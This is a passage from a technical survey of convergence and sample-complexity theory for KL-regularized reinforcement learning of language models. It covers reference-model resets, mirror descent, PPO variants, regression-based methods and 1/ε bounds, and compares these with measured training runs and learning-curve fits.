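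The measurements are also open to question. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that base models tend to write longer answers than trained ones, so a limit on response length cuts off more of the base models' answers and can create or hide a crossover. The paper compares DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 prompts at limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and finds that the conclusion the data support about a crossover depends on the limit.

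## Resetting the reference model during training

If the reference model is fixed, a KL penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal reward can be too weak to prevent coverage collapse. Huang and colleagues keep β large and update the reference model during training. They maximise J_β for a while, make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat. Each round moves the policy only a short distance, but the gains accumulate over successive rounds.

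### Mirror descent on policies

Suppose every round finds the exact maximiser of its objective. If π_t is the reference, the next policy is proportional to π_t(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Every round applies the same factor, so after t rounds

π_t(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(t·r(y)/β)

where π_base is the base model, from which training starts. This procedure is policy mirror descent. An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a multiple of the squared distance moved. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure, here the KL divergence.

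The same formula gives the optimal policy for a fixed reference π_base and a penalty weight of β/t. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the good response has probability 0.45 after one round, 0.86 after two, 0.98 after three and 0.9996 after five. The probability after five rounds is also the optimum for a fixed reference with β = 0.1. If each round is solved exactly, resetting changes the steps training takes to reach a policy, but a fixed reference with a smaller penalty weight can reach the same policy.

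This equivalence also yields a convergence rate. Let q be the probability that the base model gives an optimal response to a prompt. By the earlier bound on the reward gap for a fixed reference, the maximiser with weight β/t has an expected reward within (β/t)·log(1/q) of the best. The average of log(1/q) over prompts is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/q, which is the base model's coverage C_base. Hence

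J* − J(π_t) ≤ β·log(C_base)/t

where J is the expected reward without a penalty and J* is its maximum. Coverage never gets worse along the way. Each round multiplies the probability of an optimal response by exp(r_max/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β) under the current policy, and this ratio is at least 1.

For C_base = 1,000, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 690 exact rounds. The number actually needed depends on the rewards. For a single prompt whose best response has probability 0.001 and reward 1, 12 rounds are enough if all other responses have reward 0. About 440 are necessary if the others have reward 0.9875, so no bound that depends only on coverage could be much smaller.

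### Natural policy gradient

Mirror descent has a close relative that needs no inner rounds. For a softmax linear policy with reward r = w·φ, the gradient of the expected reward is F(θ)w, where F is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy. Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F, which leaves the update

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + αw

This is exact mirror descent with β = 1/α. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps the factor F, which makes the scores of likely responses move faster than those of unlikely ones. This is why the second-best response gains on the best one in the example of coverage collapse.

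With a fixed reference and a KL penalty, the gradient is βF(θ)(θ* − θ), and each natural gradient step multiplies the distance to θ* by 1 − αβ. Convergence is therefore linear, at a rate that does not depend on the smallest probability or eigenvalue, and a single step reaches the optimum when α = 1/β. The step is hard to compute because F has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights, and estimating its effect on rare responses takes many samples.

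*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proves linear convergence for tasks with many steps, where the value of an action changes as the policy improves. Close to the optimum, convergence becomes quadratic, meaning each error is proportional to the square of the one before. These rates assume a softmax table and exact values for every action, but the paper also shows that the algorithm remains stable when the values contain errors. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Cayci, He and Srikant, 2021) extends the analysis to softmax linear policies. It proves a rate of Õ(1/T) under weak conditions and a linear rate under stronger ones. In both cases, the error falls only to a floor set by how well the features can represent the action values.

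*Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) analyses mirror descent with a regulariser in the objective, in addition to the KL term that keeps each new policy close to the current one. The exact method converges linearly. With sampled data, it needs O(1/ε) samples if the regulariser is strongly convex and O(1/ε²) if it is only convex.

These results do not show what a good base model contributes. Huang and colleagues point out that some earlier guarantees, including Lan's, assume that training starts from a uniform policy, and that others depend on the smallest probability an optimal action has during training. Coverage collapse can make that probability exponentially small.

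### How accurately each round must be solved

Gradient steps on sampled responses only approximate the maximiser of each round, and the errors can build up. Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues says how much error is tolerable. For a run of t rounds, write π*_s for the exact maximiser in round s and π_{s+1} for the policy that training actually finds. If

KL(π_{s+1}‖π*_s) ≤ 1/(64·C_base·t²·log(et))

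in every round, the final policy has an expected reward within β·log(2C_base)/t of the maximum. This is the rate for exact rounds with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm. The theorem holds for any kind of policy that gives every response a positive probability.

The tolerance depends on C_base because the divergence is an average over responses. An optimal response with probability 1/1,000 hardly affects that average, so a policy can be close to the target overall and still have lost much of that response's probability. In the proof, errors of size e in each round add roughly 3.3β·√(C_base·e·log(et)) to the final gap. To keep this below a multiple of β/t, e must shrink as 1/t².

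With C_base = 1,000, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, training needs about 760 rounds, and the tolerance is 3.5 × 10⁻¹². With these values, the theorem also guarantees that, on at least 82% of prompts, the probability of an optimal response never drops below half its value under the base model.

### Why a strong penalty makes each round easy

Huang and colleagues next bound the work each round takes for an algorithm they call PPO-NoClip. Each round draws a batch of responses from the current reference and takes K gradient steps on it, weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference. The policy after K steps becomes the next reference. The analysis covers softmax linear policies with rewards linear in the same features.

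Under these assumptions, the maximiser of a round has parameters θ_t + w/β, at distance ‖w‖/β from the start. With exact gradients and small steps, the parameters stay within ‖w‖/β of this target, because F has no negative eigenvalues and so their distance from it never increases. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times ‖w‖, which is at least the largest reward. Moving the parameters by ‖w‖/β changes any log-probability by at most 2B/β, so no response can be more than e^(2B/β) times as likely under the target as under the current policy. The current parameters are also within 2‖w‖/β of the reference parameters, so no response can be more than e^(4B/β) times as likely under the current policy as under the reference.

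Sampling noise doubles both exponents in the proof, so at β = B the limits are e⁴ (about 55) and e⁸ (about 3,000). Both are large, but neither depends on ε, coverage or the number of responses. With β = 0.01B, the exponents would be 100 times larger, and the limits would be too large to be useful.

The ratio to the target matters because of an inequality that takes the place of the Łojasiewicz inequality. If m is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the current policy, then

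J_β(π*) − J_β(π_θ) ≤ (m/2)·⟨∇J_β(θ), θ* − θ⟩

A large value gap therefore means the gradient has a large component towards θ*, so the next step brings the parameters noticeably closer to it. Since the distance cannot become negative, the gap cannot stay large for long. With exact gradients and β = B, the gap is at most 44B/K after K steps. This rate is slower than linear convergence, but the bound does not depend on the smallest probability.

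The ratio to the reference limits the weights on reused responses, which controls the sampling noise. An on-policy version draws a fresh batch at every step, so it does not need these weights, but it still needs the strong penalty to keep m small.

Setting β = B and adding up the rounds gives the totals for PPO-NoClip:

- Õ(C_base·B³/ε³) gradient steps;
- d + log(1/δ) times as many sampled responses, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

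The number of steps grows as ε⁻³ and almost linearly with coverage. One factor of 1/ε comes from the number of rounds, and the other two come from the accuracy each round needs. In the example behind the exponential lower bound, C_base is 6 and B is about 1.4, so the number of steps grows as ε⁻³ instead of exponentially.

The theorem's explicit constants are very large. For C_base = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it prescribes about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps per round and 4 × 10²⁰ in total. With 4,096 features and δ = 0.1, it prescribes about 3 × 10²⁶ responses. By comparison, if the base model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving an optimal response to a prompt, drawing 4,600 responses and keeping the best gives an optimal one 99% of the time.

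On the lower-bound example, the theorem proves that resetting the reference model is faster than gradient ascent without a penalty. At ε = 0.001, training with resets is guaranteed to succeed within about 3 × 10²⁰ steps, while gradient ascent without a penalty and with α = 0.2 needs at least 4 × 10²⁵. The lower bound that allows for a fixed-reference penalty is weaker, and it exceeds the guarantee for resets only when ε is below about 0.00002.

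Huang and colleagues also ran PPO-NoClip with exact gradients on the 102-response problem in which REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. When they reset the reference model every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and training converged faster, without the long plateau.

Immediately after a reset, the log-ratio is zero for every response, and so is the gradient of the penalty. Resetting after every step therefore gives the same updates as REINFORCE without a penalty, and coverage collapses in the same way. Huang and colleagues note that training code commonly takes only one to four gradient steps on each batch, and they argue that each round should run long enough to get close to its target.

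### What clipping adds

For softmax linear policies, the penalty already limits the probability ratios, so clipping them at similar thresholds would have no effect. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, and a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the batch.

Huang and colleagues analyse a second algorithm, PPO-Lite, which clips the weights on the rewards but still penalises the KL divergence from the latest reference. For rewards between −R and R, clipping outside the range from e^(−2R/β) to e^(2R/β) does not change the target policy. The number of responses needed then depends on the thresholds instead of the largest ratio. With β = R, the total number of responses is Õ(C_base·R³/ε³) times (log|Π| + log(1/δ)), where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, which they assume is finite.

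The benefit is purely statistical. The theorem assumes that each round ends near the global maximum of the clipped objective, and does not give the number of gradient steps needed to reach it. Clipping also makes the objective non-smooth, which may slow optimisation. It is still unknown whether clipping could preserve coverage without a KL penalty.

In the formula, the clipping range depends on β. At β = R the range is 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. Fitting the target inside the usual range would require a β of about 11R, and therefore about 11 times as many rounds as at β = R.

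### Fitting log-ratios by least squares

Some training methods reset the reference without any visible KL penalty. Taking logarithms in the formula for a round's target π* gives

β·log(π*(y)/π_t(y)) = r(y) − b*

where b* = β·log E[exp(r/β)], averaged over responses from π_t. A model can therefore learn the target by regression. It samples responses from π_t and minimises the squared difference between the two sides, with π_θ in place of π*. The current policy appears in the denominator of the ratio, so the reference resets whenever a new round begins. The method needs no importance weights.

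Estimating b* is harder, because rare responses with high rewards can dominate the average of exp(r/β). Moonshot AI's 2025 model Kimi K2 was trained with the mean reward instead. The paper on its predecessor, Kimi K1.5, discusses both the mean and an estimate of b*. The mean is never above b*, and using it adds β²·KL(π_t‖π_θ)² to the loss for each prompt, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the good response has a probability of 45% under the target policy, but 35% under the policy that minimizes the loss with the mean reward.

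A larger β reduces this bias. Huang and colleagues prove that, for softmax linear policies, the Kimi-style loss with the mean reward converges if β grows roughly as 1/√ε, which means more rounds. REBEL, a 2024 method, removes b* by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt. The guarantees depend on ε as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors:

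| Method | Treatment of b* | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-style, mean reward | Replaces it with the mean | ε^(−7/2) | ε^(−7/2) |
| Kimi-style, estimated b* | Estimates it from about 1/ε responses per prompt | ε^(−3) | ε^(−4) |
| REBEL with both responses from π_t | Cancels it | ε^(−3) | ε^(−3) |
| PPO-NoClip | Does not need it | ε^(−3) | ε^(−3) |

The theorem for the mean reward applies to plain gradient descent with the mean estimated from separate responses, whereas Kimi K2 uses the Muon optimiser and estimates the mean from the same responses it uses for the gradient.

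Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, corrects the mean differently, by setting the regression's intercept to the mean reward plus β·KL(π_t‖π_θ). This removes the extra term in the loss and makes the target the minimiser again. A single response is not enough to estimate that divergence over whole responses, so Zhang applies the same regression to each token, where the divergence can be computed from the model's next-token probabilities. The token-level version uses one response per prompt, which suits agents whose tasks take minutes. However, the product of its token-level targets does not generally equal the response-level target. The paper proves that the gradients and the minimiser are correct, but does not bound the number of rounds.

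Sampling from the current policy does not by itself reset the reference model. For example, online versions of direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of responses, draw new pairs from the current policy but keep the base model as the reference. They have the same optimum as J_β with a fixed reference, and Huang and colleagues expect them to have the same risk of collapse.

### Rounds that do not depend on response length

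In Regularized Score Centering, the method of Bai and colleagues, the sampling policy is also the reference, so new sampling weights bring a new reference. For the version with capped importance weights and β = 2, matching the best of N responses from the initial model to within ε takes

4·log(6N/ε)

rounds. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 54. This is far below the 760 rounds above, partly because the rewards are only 0 or 1. In each round, the exact target then multiplies the odds of success by at least 1 + 1/β, or 1.5.

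The number of rounds does not grow with response length because the target policy makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the sampling policy does, or 1.65 times at β = 2. At each token, the log-ratio of the target to the sampling policy is at most the change in expected reward that the token brings, divided by β. Over a response, these changes add up to the final reward minus the initial expected reward, which is at most 1. A limit of 1/2 on each token's log-ratio would by itself allow a factor of e⁵⁰⁰ over 1,000 tokens. Without the penalty, the proof has to limit each token's log-ratio to 1/(8H) for responses of H tokens, and it then needs about 850,000 rounds.

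The theorem requires a very accurate fit in every round. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, each fit must come within about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the best value that any policy could achieve on the data without moving any token's log-probability by more than 1/2. More optimisation may not achieve this, because the network cannot represent some policies. The proof also excludes tools with random outputs. The sample bound still depends on response length, and for 1,000 tokens and groups of eight responses, it requires more than 10¹⁵ prompts per round.

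Bai and colleagues trained with β = 0.01 or 0.001, values for which they prove no convergence rate. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, score centering with capped weights averaged 52.2 over three runs without the penalty and 74.8 over three runs with it. The standard deviation without the penalty was 30. On mathematics with a dense model, adding the penalty changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point.

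### Resets in training runs

Developers adopted resets before this theory existed, and for a different reason. *ProRL*, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's running averages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated) explains that without resets, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from the fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same problem and uses the same remedy throughout training.

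A fixed reference should produce such a stall even without coverage collapse. As the policy approaches π*, the gradients of the reward and the penalty come closer to cancelling, so the updates shrink. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, this happens as the probability of the good response approaches 45%, and one reset raises that limit to 86%. A stall that ends after a reset is evidence that the penalty was limiting the policy, but not that the best responses had become rare.

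According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath's recipe updates the reference model when it retrains the reward model, and DeepSeek-R1's updates it periodically. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of past parameters as the reference, so the reference changes gradually.

### What a moving reference gives up

The step counts above apply only to softmax linear policies with rewards linear in the same features. Theorem 3.1 also covers networks, but only if each round comes extremely close to its target. A network may be unable to represent that target, as in the three-response example with a single feature. The analysis of Huang and colleagues also treats each response as a single action, and the probability ratio for a long response can be very large.

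Resetting also defeats the penalty's original purpose of keeping the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable. A moving reference limits the change in each round but not the total change. After 760 exact rounds at β = 1, the relative probability of two responses whose rewards differ by 1 has changed by a factor of e⁷⁶⁰. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, every round makes responses of that kind more likely.

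Stopping early restores some protection, because the number of rounds determines how far the policy can move from the base model. Running t exact rounds gives the same policy as a fixed reference with weight β/t. A developer who trusts the reward only near the base model would therefore have to stop after a few rounds. The resulting policy is also the optimum for a fixed reference with a smaller β, so resets can make it easier to reach but cannot increase its reward.

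## Sample-complexity results of order 1/ε

In the guarantee for PPO-NoClip, the number of sampled responses grows as ε^(−3). Several other papers prove that a KL penalty reduces sample complexity to order 1/ε, but their bounds cover only the rated responses needed to estimate an unknown reward. The learner then computes the optimal regularised policy for that estimate exactly. The bounds leave out the work of finding this policy, which is nearly all the work in gradient ascent.

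### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Fix one prompt. Suppose the learner has an estimate r̂ of the reward r and adopts the policy π̂ ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β). Write f = r̂ − r for the error. Since π* ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), dividing one formula by the other gives π̂ ∝ π*·exp(f/β). The value gap is β KL(π̂‖π*), by the KL identity, and substituting for π* turns it into

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = E[f] + β log E[exp(−f/β)]

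with both expectations over responses from π̂. When f is small compared with β, the second term is approximately −E[f] + Var(f)/(2β). The terms that are linear in f cancel, which leaves

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≈ Var(f)/(2β)

The variance appears because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. By Hoeffding's lemma, the gap is at most w²/(8β), where w is the difference between the largest and smallest values of f. This bound holds even when f is large.

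Older analyses used only the fact that π̂ is the best policy for r̂, which bounds the gap by w. With n ratings, w typically shrinks as 1/√n, so the older bound needs about 1/ε² ratings to guarantee a gap of at most ε. The quadratic bound is of order 1/(βn) and needs about 1/(βε). The older bound therefore requires 8β/ε times as many ratings as the quadratic bound, or 800 times as many when β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001.

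The fast 1/ε rate applies to the regularised value J_β, not to the expected reward. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, suppose the learner estimates the good response's reward as 0.9 instead of 1. The policy then gives that response a probability of 0.402 instead of 0.451, and the expected reward falls by 0.049. J_β falls by only 0.0024, because the lower penalty offsets most of that loss. If the estimation error is ten times smaller, the loss in expected reward is about ten times smaller and the loss in J_β is about a hundred times smaller.

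### The theorem of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this argument into a sample-complexity theorem. A contextual bandit is a problem in which the learner sees a prompt, gives one response and observes a noisy reward for it. The learner also has a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The algorithm has two stages:

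1. Draw m responses from the reference model, fit a reward function to their ratings by least squares, and compute the optimal regularised policy for it.
2. Draw n responses from that policy, refit the reward function to all the ratings, and output the optimal policy for the new fit.

For rewards of bounded size, the output is within order ε of the maximum of J_β with high probability if

m is of order D² log N/β², and n is of order log N/(βε)

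where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate closely.

The coefficient D² measures how well the reference model's responses reveal differences between candidate functions. It is the largest ratio of two candidates' squared difference on a single response to their average squared difference over the reference model's responses. Requiring a small D² is stricter than requiring good coverage in Huang and colleagues' sense, which concerns only optimal responses. For a table with one prompt, D² is one divided by the smallest reference probability. For rewards linear in d features that vary independently, D² is at least d, and a well-chosen reference model can bring it close to d.

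The first stage makes the reward error at most β on every response the reference can produce. Each response is then at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under the policies that matter for the final loss as under the policy that generates the second batch. Errors that would lower the policy's value therefore show up in the second batch, and n does not depend on D². Here D² only adds a fixed number of samples, whereas earlier bounds multiplied the whole sample count by a coverage coefficient.

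The fixed size of the first stage is why the theorem gives a 1/ε rate only when ε is "sufficiently small". Ignoring constants, the second stage is larger than the first only if ε is below β/D². With 4,096 features, β = 0.1 and the smallest possible D², that threshold is about 0.00002. At these values, the explicit constant in the proof makes m at least 52 million times log(2N/δ), where δ is a failure probability, and log N also grows with the number of features. For a table of whole 1,000-token responses, D² is at least 10⁵¹⁷⁶.

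Zhao and colleagues also prove that the rate cannot be improved in general. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, every algorithm needs, on some problem, a number of samples of at least the order of

min(log N/(βε), log N/ε²)

The proof switches from one expression to the other at ε = β/64. If people compare pairs of responses instead of rating each one, the upper bound gains a factor of e^B for rewards up to B.

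### Weaker conditions on the data

A later paper, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025), relaxes the requirement on D² by using pessimism, which means subtracting a larger margin from a reward estimate the more uncertain it is. This helps the policy avoid responses whose rewards are overestimated because there is little data on them. The reference model then needs to cover only the responses that the optimal policy produces. This coverage is measured by C*, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y). C* is at most e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, and it is 10 in the two-response example with β = 0.1.

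*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible gap after n samples, up to logarithmic factors, for a table with S prompts and A responses. The gap is SAC*/(βn) when β is above about √(SAC*/n), and √(SAC*/n) when β is below that threshold. The factor A makes this result useless when each response in the table is a whole response from a language model.

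The 1/ε rate can be achieved without pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) achieves it by using the estimates without adjustment, which works because every policy that could be optimal stays within a bounded ratio of the reference. However, in the comparison by Ji and colleagues, the resulting bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. The 1/ε rate holds for the forward KL as well as the reverse KL. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove the forward case in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, where the rate again returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

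Some papers instead measure regret, the sum of the value gaps over all T rounds of data collection. If the gap at round t is of order 1/(βt), the regret is of order log(T)/β. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a logarithmic bound of this kind. For K responses to a single prompt, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that the regret is about K log²(T)/β if β is at least √(K/T), and about √(KT) if β is smaller. With four responses and a million rounds, this threshold is β = 0.002.

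### Tasks with many steps

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies tasks with a table of K state–action pairs and an effective length of H = 1/(1−γ) steps. The rewards are known, and the unknown is which state follows each action. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any pair it asks about. It queries every pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and computes the optimal regularised policy for the estimated task. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed is

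KH³/(ε·max(ε, β)) + KH

No algorithm can do better when ε is below a constant times min(H, H²/β), even if it uses earlier results to choose each query. Without a penalty, the best possible count is KH³/ε². The penalty therefore reduces the count by a factor of β/ε when ε is below β, and doesn't reduce it otherwise.

Earlier 1/ε bounds for this setting, including Lan's, contained a factor of H⁵. Applying the quadratic argument directly gives H⁴, because it sums the worst squared error at each of H steps. Liu reduces this to H³ by showing that errors at successive states are linked, so they cannot all be at their worst together. In simulations of a small task with H = 40, the measured gap fell as 1/√N until N, the number of queries per pair, was near H³/β², and then as 1/N, as the theorem predicts.

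Ordinary text generation is almost the reverse of this setting, because the learner knows the transitions and has to discover the reward. The theorem is more relevant to agents whose tools or users respond unpredictably. A transcript never returns to an earlier state, and Liu proves that in that case the gap for large N is at most of order H²/(βN) instead of H³/(βN). But K would then be the number of possible transcripts, which is too many for any simulator to query one by one.

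### From reward data to gradient ascent

All these learners can compute π̂ exactly. Zhao and colleagues call this step a planning oracle and suggest approximating it by, for example, rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference model and accepts those with higher estimated reward with higher probability. The approximation can require many draws. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count draws from the model separately from reward queries. For softmax linear policies and rewards up to R, they show that every algorithm needs at least about min(C*, e^(R/β)) draws on some problems, even where a modest number of reward queries would be enough. For example, if π* makes some response a million times as likely as the reference model does, and e^(R/β) is more than a million, the bound is about a million draws.

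Suppose gradient ascent takes the place of the oracle. Let a = w²/(8β) be the bound on the loss from the reward error alone, and suppose the optimiser stops within b of the maximum of the *estimated* objective. By Pinsker's inequality, the final policy is then within

(√a + √b)²

of the maximum of the true J_β. This is at most 2(a + b), so an imperfect optimiser does not spoil the fast statistical rate. But a theorem about gradient ascent still has to supply b. The O(1/√T) theorem can't, because it bounds only the gradient. Nor does the ε^(−4) lower bound contradict a 1/ε rate, since it counts gradient queries on worst-case smooth functions. When a program can score any response cheaply, reward data are not scarce and b is the main concern.

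For a softmax table, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, prove a 1/ε rate for stochastic gradient ascent itself. They add a correction after each update. If a response's probability has fallen too far below its reference probability, the algorithm raises it and takes the difference from the response whose probability has grown most relative to the reference. With a suitable threshold, this never lowers the regularised value. Noise can therefore no longer push the policy into the flat region, and the Łojasiewicz inequality holds with a single constant μ. For batches of m samples, the last iterate has an expected gap of at most ε after a number of updates of order

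max(L/μ, σ²/(mεμ²))·log(Δ/ε)

For small ε, this improves on the Õ(1/ε²) samples of the two-phase method for softmax tables, but the constant is very large. With one prompt, rewards between 0 and 1 and a small β, μ is βp_ref²·e^(−32/β), where p_ref is the smallest reference probability. The factor 1/μ² then contains e^(64/β), which is about 10²⁷⁸ at β = 0.1. The correction also requires checking the probability of every response, which is impossible for a language model.

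Other incremental methods with 1/ε rates do not update θ by gradient ascent. One is Lan's mirror descent. Zhao and colleagues point out that its analysis assumes unbiased estimates of the action values. Another, from *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026), makes small stochastic updates to a table of action values, using a fixed dataset. Without pessimism, its bound depends exponentially on the penalty parameter and the number of steps.

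### What happens as β goes to zero

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and the learner has too little data to tell which is better. The safest policy keeps both probabilities at 1/2. By a formula that Liu uses for the lower bound, this loses β log cosh(0.05/β) in regularised value:

| β | Value lost | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
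| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 1.25 |

Four times as much data would let the learner detect a difference half as large. At β = 1, halving the difference cuts the loss to a quarter, so the loss falls as 1/n. At β = 0.001, halving the difference only halves the loss, so the loss falls as 1/√n, as it does without a penalty.

The earlier guarantee of an expected reward within 2ε of the best needs β = ε/log(1/q), where q is the reference probability of the best responses. Putting this β into 1/(βε) gives log(1/q)/ε², which loses the advantage of the 1/ε rate. The 1/ε theorems therefore do not conflict with the 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) makes the same point about tasks with many steps. Even on the regularised objective, the β of 0.04 from the original GRPO run reduces the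 sample count by a factor of only about 4 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, and a β of 0.001 does not reduce it at all.

The sample bound for gradient ascent is worse because its constants keep growing as β shrinks, even after the statistical bound has levelled off at 1/ε². When Labbi and colleagues shrink β in proportion to ε to reach the best unpenalized reward, their bound for softmax policies becomes exponential in 1/ε. They lower it to about ε^(−12) by replacing both the softmax function and the KL penalty with versions based on the Tsallis divergence.

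## Measured training runs compared with the bounds

With their explicit constants, many of the theorems so far require billions of updates or more, while real runs take a few hundred to a few thousand. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with compute, and their longest run took 7,400 updates. Other open reports describe shorter runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines training with limited supervision, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies why trained models lose variety, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses interpretability methods to supply rewards for open-ended tasks.

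| Source | Updates | Responses per update | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | up to 7,400 | 768 in most runs | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | 1,120 | 1,024 | 10⁻⁶ at its peak | 0 |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | 496 | 512 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| Ge and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 400 to 500 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
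| *Features as Rewards* | 360 | 32,768 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |

A training run with few updates can still need a lot of compute to generate the responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports using more than 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Why the O(1/√T) bound has no known value here

Computing the bound requires values for Δ, σ and L. Nobody knows the highest J_β that a given network can reach, but Δ is at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training starts at the reference model. Developers could estimate σ by comparing gradients from several batches at the same parameters, though only at parameters that the run visits. L is harder to estimate because it has to bound the curvature along every step the run might take. Measurements at a few points give only a lower bound on L, and there may be no finite L over a transformer's full parameter space.

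The run with 496 updates is the closest in the table to the theorem's setting because it makes exactly one update per batch. Suppose Δ = 1, every response adds independent gradient noise with σ = 1, and the learning rate minimizes the bound. The root-mean-square gradient norm is then at most 0.08 if L = 1 and at most 6.4 if L = 10,000. A training log isn't enough to determine which value of L is closer to the true one.

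Using the reported learning rate does not give a useful bound either. With α = 10⁻⁶ and 496 updates, the term 2Δ/(αT) alone is about 4,000. But that formula is for plain gradient ascent, and these runs normally use Adam.

### The shape of learning curves

Khatri and colleagues fit the share of correct answers, R, as a function of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. R follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They measured R every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers to each, and left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits.

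For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, with A = 0.645, closely predicted the rest of the run, which ended at 100,000. Training of Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, followed a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours until 45,000 GPU-hours.

The first test is a fairly weak check on the formula. With the fitted values B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909, the formula puts the model at 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the predicted rise in pass rate is at most 0.03. Three repeated runs of a smaller setup gave an error margin of 0.02 for A. The test therefore mainly shows that the run stayed stable near its ceiling, which several other methods failed to do. The Scout run is a somewhat stronger check, with a predicted rise of up to 0.06.

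The choice of formula strongly affects the predicted ceiling. A power law fitted to the same 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicts a ceiling of 1.0, and one fitted starting at 5,000 GPU-hours predicts 0.74, but the actual curve levels off near 0.65.

Some seemingly minor choices changed the ceiling, A. Computing the network's final layer in 32-bit precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. The upper clipping limit also changed A for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower limits. By contrast, in the convergence theorem of Huang, Hsieh and colleagues for PPO-Clip, the clipping range affects only the constant. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, however, undoing any single choice barely changed the ceiling and mostly affected how fast the model approached it.

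Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same S-shaped curve against a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over those 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off like the S-shaped curve. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

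Many runs are too short to distinguish between the two. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, under its fixed compute budgets, most runs covered only the early part of the S-shaped curve, before any levelling off.

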